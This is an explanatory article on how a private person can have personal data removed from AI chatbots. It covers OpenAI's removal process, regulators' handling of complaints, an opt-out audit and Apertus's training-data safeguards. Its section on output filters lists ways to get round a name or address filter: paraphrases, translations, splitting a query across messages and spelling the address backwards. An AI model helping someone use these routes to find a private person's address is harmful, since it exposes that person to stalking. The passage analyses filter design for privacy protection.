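OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Joan has a fairly strong case, because she has no public role and the company considers effects on a person's safety. Her case for removing her address is a little weaker, because OpenAI also considers whether information comes from an official register, as deed information does, though it says this doesn't automatically justify keeping the information available. The company can refuse a request if it has a lawful reason. It doesn't investigate disputed facts,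 so someone who complains about an error has to supply the evidence.

If OpenAI agrees, it promises to stop the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't mention deleting anything from its training data or changing a model's weights. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* lists the other options on OpenAI's privacy portal, most of which are for people who use ChatGPT. "Do not train on my content", for example, presumably covers what Joan types or uploads, but not a page about her that a crawler copied.

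### What OpenAI can find in its training data

In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models, and later complained to the Dutch data protection authority about the response. The case moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has a European subsidiary. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) summarizes how OpenAI said it handles requests about training data.

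OpenAI said that it doesn't link information in its training data to particular people and has no index for finding them. It can search for a specific identifier that it has verified, such as an email address. It searched for this person's email address and found nothing, but acknowledged that such a search can't find everything about someone. If Joan verified only her email address, the search would miss a people-search page that listed only her name, home address and phone number.

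The person also objected to OpenAI training on their data. The company promised to filter their verified details out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account, but it promised nothing about its existing models. The record doesn't show whether OpenAI would drop a whole page that contained the email address or only the email address. This could matter a lot to Joan, because removing just her email address from a page would leave her street address for the next model to learn.

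The Irish regulator never ruled on whether this was enough. The person was still dissatisfied in October 2024, and OpenAI made its promise in November. The regulator then asked the person to say if they were unhappy with the outcome, heard nothing more, and treated the complaint as settled. It closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the original request.

### Other developers, and EPIC's audit

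Google, Meta and Anthropic have also accepted requests from people who don't use their products. Google has let people object to its use of their data in Gemini, or ask it to correct Gemini's answers, where the law gives them those rights. In 2023, Meta set up a form for requests about data it had obtained from third parties. Wired reported that October that Meta told artists who used the form to supply evidence that their personal information appeared in its AI's answers. In its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic invited requests by email and warned that acting on requests about training data was complex. These procedures may have changed since.

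It can be hard to find out what a company offers. *Good Luck Opting Out* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2026), a study for the advocacy group EPIC, examined the opt-out processes of 38 companies, including 15 data brokers and five AI developers. It counted Google and Meta twice, once for social media and once for AI. Each researcher separately went through every company's process in a clean browser session, noted manipulative design, and stopped just before submitting the request.

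The table gives four of the researchers' findings for the AI developers. "Not reported" means the researchers did not list the company as having the problem.

| Company | No clear link from homepage | No clear link from privacy policy | Several separate forms | Login required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
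| Meta (Llama) | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All 38 companies | At least 15 | At least 17 | At least 15 | At least 11 |

A login requirement is particularly awkward for someone whose details came from a broker, since they may have no account and would have to give the company more data to create one. OpenAI says people don't need an account to request removal. This doesn't contradict the finding about OpenAI, because Kraczon and Sherman looked for a way to opt out of the sale and sharing of personal data, which is a different request. They found no such option at OpenAI, only the one for removing information from ChatGPT's answers.

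Anthropic had no opt-out form and told people to change their privacy settings, reject cookies and use a browser signal called Global Privacy Control. These steps may limit what Anthropic passes to advertisers, but they don't affect pages its crawler has already copied.

Kraczon and Sherman also criticize OpenAI for not telling people plainly that it may have already scraped their data for training and won't remove that data from its systems, even if it filters ChatGPT's answers. At least 14 of the 38 companies did not clearly state the limits of their opt-outs. Because the researchers never submitted a request, the study can't show whether any of the companies would have honored one.

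### How an output filter works

An output filter is a check that blocks certain content from a model's answers and leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI doesn't explain how it blocks information about people who ask for removal, but a simple filter could work like this:

1. The company puts Joan's name, or the details she wants blocked, on a list.
2. The model writes an answer as usual.
3. A separate program converts the answer to a standard format, for example by ignoring capital letters, and compares it with the list.
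4. If the program finds a match, it cuts the answer off, removes the matching words or shows a refusal instead.

The company has to decide what to put on the list. Blocking Joan's name would stop the chatbot from saying anything about her, while blocking only her address would still let it discuss her garden club. The table shows how each choice would affect some possible answers.

| What the model writes | If the filter blocks "Joan Tarrow" | If the filter blocks "418 Alder Court" |
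|---|---|---|
| Joan Tarrow lives at 418 Alder Court. | Blocked | Blocked |
| Joan Tarrow, a chemist in Leeds, has won a prize. | Blocked by mistake | Allowed |
| A bakery has opened at 418 Alder Court, Denver. | Allowed | Blocked by mistake |
| Joanie Tarrow lives at 418 Alder Ct. | Missed | Missed |
| She lives on Alder Court, two doors up from 414. | Missed | Missed |
| Джоан Тарроу живёт по адресу Олдер-Корт, 418. | Missed | Missed |

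The company could avoid most of the mistakes by blocking only answers that contain both the name and the address. But then a stranger could ask who lives at 418 Alder Court and get the answer "Joan", or ask for the street in one message and the house number in the next. The company could also add spellings and translations to the list, though a user can always ask for a form that isn't on it, such as the address spelled backwards.

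A more sophisticated filter uses a second AI model to check whether an answer reveals a private person's details. It can recognize a paraphrase or a Russian translation, and it doesn't need a list of everyone who has asked for removal. But it has to guess whether the Joan Tarrow in the answer is a private person or the chemist, and whether the address belongs to a home or a bakery.

Timing is another difficulty, because chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks only finished answers would be too late, and one that checks words as they appear has to hold a few back, or the user may see "418 Alder" before the filter recognizes the address.

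None of this protects Joan from someone who runs an open-weight model without the filter.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer. It would begin an answer, then stop and show an error message. They soon found several other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI fixed the problem for David Mayer, saying one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, but gave little explanation for the others.

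At least two of the men had good reason to object to what ChatGPT wrote about them. In 2023, Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as a culprit in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented.

The way the answers broke off suggests that a filter was blocking the names, not that the names were gone from the models. Users also reported that OpenAI's service for software developers produced the names. If so, OpenAI had blocked the names in ChatGPT, but the underlying models could still produce them.

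The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false stories, but it also affected everyone else with those names. Another David Faber would have had trouble getting ChatGPT to draft a letter signed with his own name. Users also began to guess who had complained and why. The CNIL sees the same danger in lists of people who have objected.

### noyb's complaints

OpenAI had already given this drawback as a reason for refusing a request earlier in 2024, from a man whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Austria's data protection authority that April. Its announcement, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), called him only a public figure, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he himself was the complainant.

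Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, the company replied that it couldn't correct the data. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI also argued that the accuracy of large language models was still an area of active research.

The first reason is partly right, because methods for editing weights are unreliable. The second is less convincing, because OpenAI could presumably have blocked answers that gave both Schrems's name and a date of birth while still letting ChatGPT discuss his work. The filter would have missed some wrong dates and blocked the right one too, but Schrems had no objection to ChatGPT saying it didn't know. OpenAI now accepts requests about inaccurate information, so it has apparently found blocking workable in at least some cases.

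noyb also complained that OpenAI had not told Schrems what data it held about him, where the data came from or who had received it. It asked the Austrian authority to investigate, order the company to comply and impose a fine. In September 2024, the authority decided that the case was not its responsibility alone, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a unit of the Irish regulator, according to the case log noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. It was still pending in late 2025.

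The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, ChatGPT claimed that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. All of this was false, but the answer correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI later updated its model to correct the story.

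noyb wants the authorities to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. Fine-tuning would change the weights, which goes further than anything OpenAI offers through its form. But it might only teach the model not to tell the story. Nor could Holmen solve the problem by having records deleted, because the murders were presumably never in any record. The Irish regulator took the lead on this complaint too and was still handling it in October 2026, according to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

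### Apertus

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. Anyone can download its weights and the code for rebuilding its training data, so outsiders can check how its developers handled personal data in much more detail than they can for ChatGPT. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the developers obtained no private datasets from third parties for version 1.5. A file bought from a broker is therefore an unlikely source of Joan's details, but the model trained on a lot of crawled text, which could include them.

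Developers that respect robots.txt, the file a website uses to refuse crawlers, usually apply only the rules in force when the crawler visited. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe applying later refusals to older pages. They took the million English sites and the million sites in other languages that had contributed the most text to two large web corpora, and downloaded each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers from certain pages, they removed those pages from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

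If Joan's people-search site blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, the developers would have removed the page about her from a 2016 crawl, even though the site had allowed crawlers then. This improves on using old crawls unchanged, but the site's owner decided whether to block crawlers, and Joan had no say. If the broker deleted her page and left robots.txt alone, the old copy would stay in the corpus. It would also stay if the site had shut down, because the developers kept text from sites whose robots.txt file they couldn't retrieve. They used the same January 2025 list for version 1.5, released in July 2026, so they missed blocks that site owners had added since.

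The developers also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers in most of the text, but left names, phone numbers and street addresses in place.

Their other safeguard limits memorization during training. About one token in every 50 doesn't count toward the model's error, so the model isn't trained to predict it. When the finished model reproduces a long passage, it tends to go wrong at one of these skipped tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The safeguard works much better for novels than for home addresses, because an address is short enough that it often contains no skipped tokens. If "418 Alder Court" takes five tokens and the skipped tokens are chosen at random, the chance that none of them falls in the address is 0.98^5, or about 90%.

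### A promised file of hashes

The developers of Apertus originally planned to handle deletion requests with an output filter that users would run themselves. In the model's use policy, quoted in the online discussion *Apertus*, they promised a regularly updated file of hash values reflecting the requests they received. Users could hash parts of the model's answers, compare them with the file and remove any matches. The developers strongly advised downloading a new file every six months.

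This is a sensible idea for a model its developers can't recall, and hashing avoids publishing a readable list of names and phone numbers. But like DROP's hashes, the file would catch only exact matches, and anyone who had it could recover the phone numbers. A stalker could also download it and hash "Joan Tarrow" to find out whether she had asked for deletion.

The filter would also work only if the people running the model applied it. The use policy makes each of them independently responsible for personal data under data protection law. A company in Europe might therefore have a strong reason to apply the file, but someone who wanted to find Joan would not.

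The developers don't seem to have published the file. In July 2026, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the download page for version 1.0, still asked users to check back for a filter and said that none was available. The plan has changed for the newer version. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* says that the developers will try to address deletion requests by updating the filters on their training data, and will release new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to replace their copies every six months. Version 1.5 came out ten months after version 1.0, so the developers will have to release new weights more often to keep this promise.

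The new plan could help Joan more than a filter on the answers, because it affects what later models learn. But the developers made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 on another 2 trillion tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller. If the first 15 trillion included her page, leaving it out of the additional text would not undo what the model already learned. Some of that might fade, as early text did in the Hubble experiments. But the extra training is only about an eighth of the larger Apertus model's total, so it would be unwise to count on this.

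### When the assistant looks up a live page

When an assistant finds Joan's address by searching the web, she only needs to have the broker delete it and doesn't have to write to the assistant's developer. Once the page is gone, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok can't open it. Search engines may show a summary or stored copy for a while, so the address might not disappear from answers right away.

A removal request to OpenAI, by contrast, should also stop ChatGPT from giving out an address it finds on another broker's site, if the company applies its filter to everything ChatGPT writes. But OpenAI says it doesn't remove anything from outside websites, so another company's assistant could still read the page. Joan may want to make both requests. The links ChatGPT cites can help with both, because OpenAI asks for them and they show her which brokers to contact.

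Some people-search sites make removal hard. Kraczon and Sherman found that Spokeo removes only the listings whose web addresses a person submits, and warns that their information may reappear without notice. Whitepages also asks for the address of each listing but charges for some full reports, so people may have to pay to find everything about themselves. Most AI assistants can't read those reports either, though one that controls a subscriber's browser might be able to.

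DROP should prevent some of these problems for Californians, because a broker that deletes someone's data has to check new records against its suppression list. But Spokeo says it collects only publicly available information, which state privacy laws exempt. Kraczon and Sherman doubt that, because Spokeo's reports include estimated salaries and hobbies, among other details. Even if they are right, an address from a deed could stay on the site.

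Joan can check the result by turning on search and asking an assistant for her address again. If it links to another people-search site, she can send her next request there.
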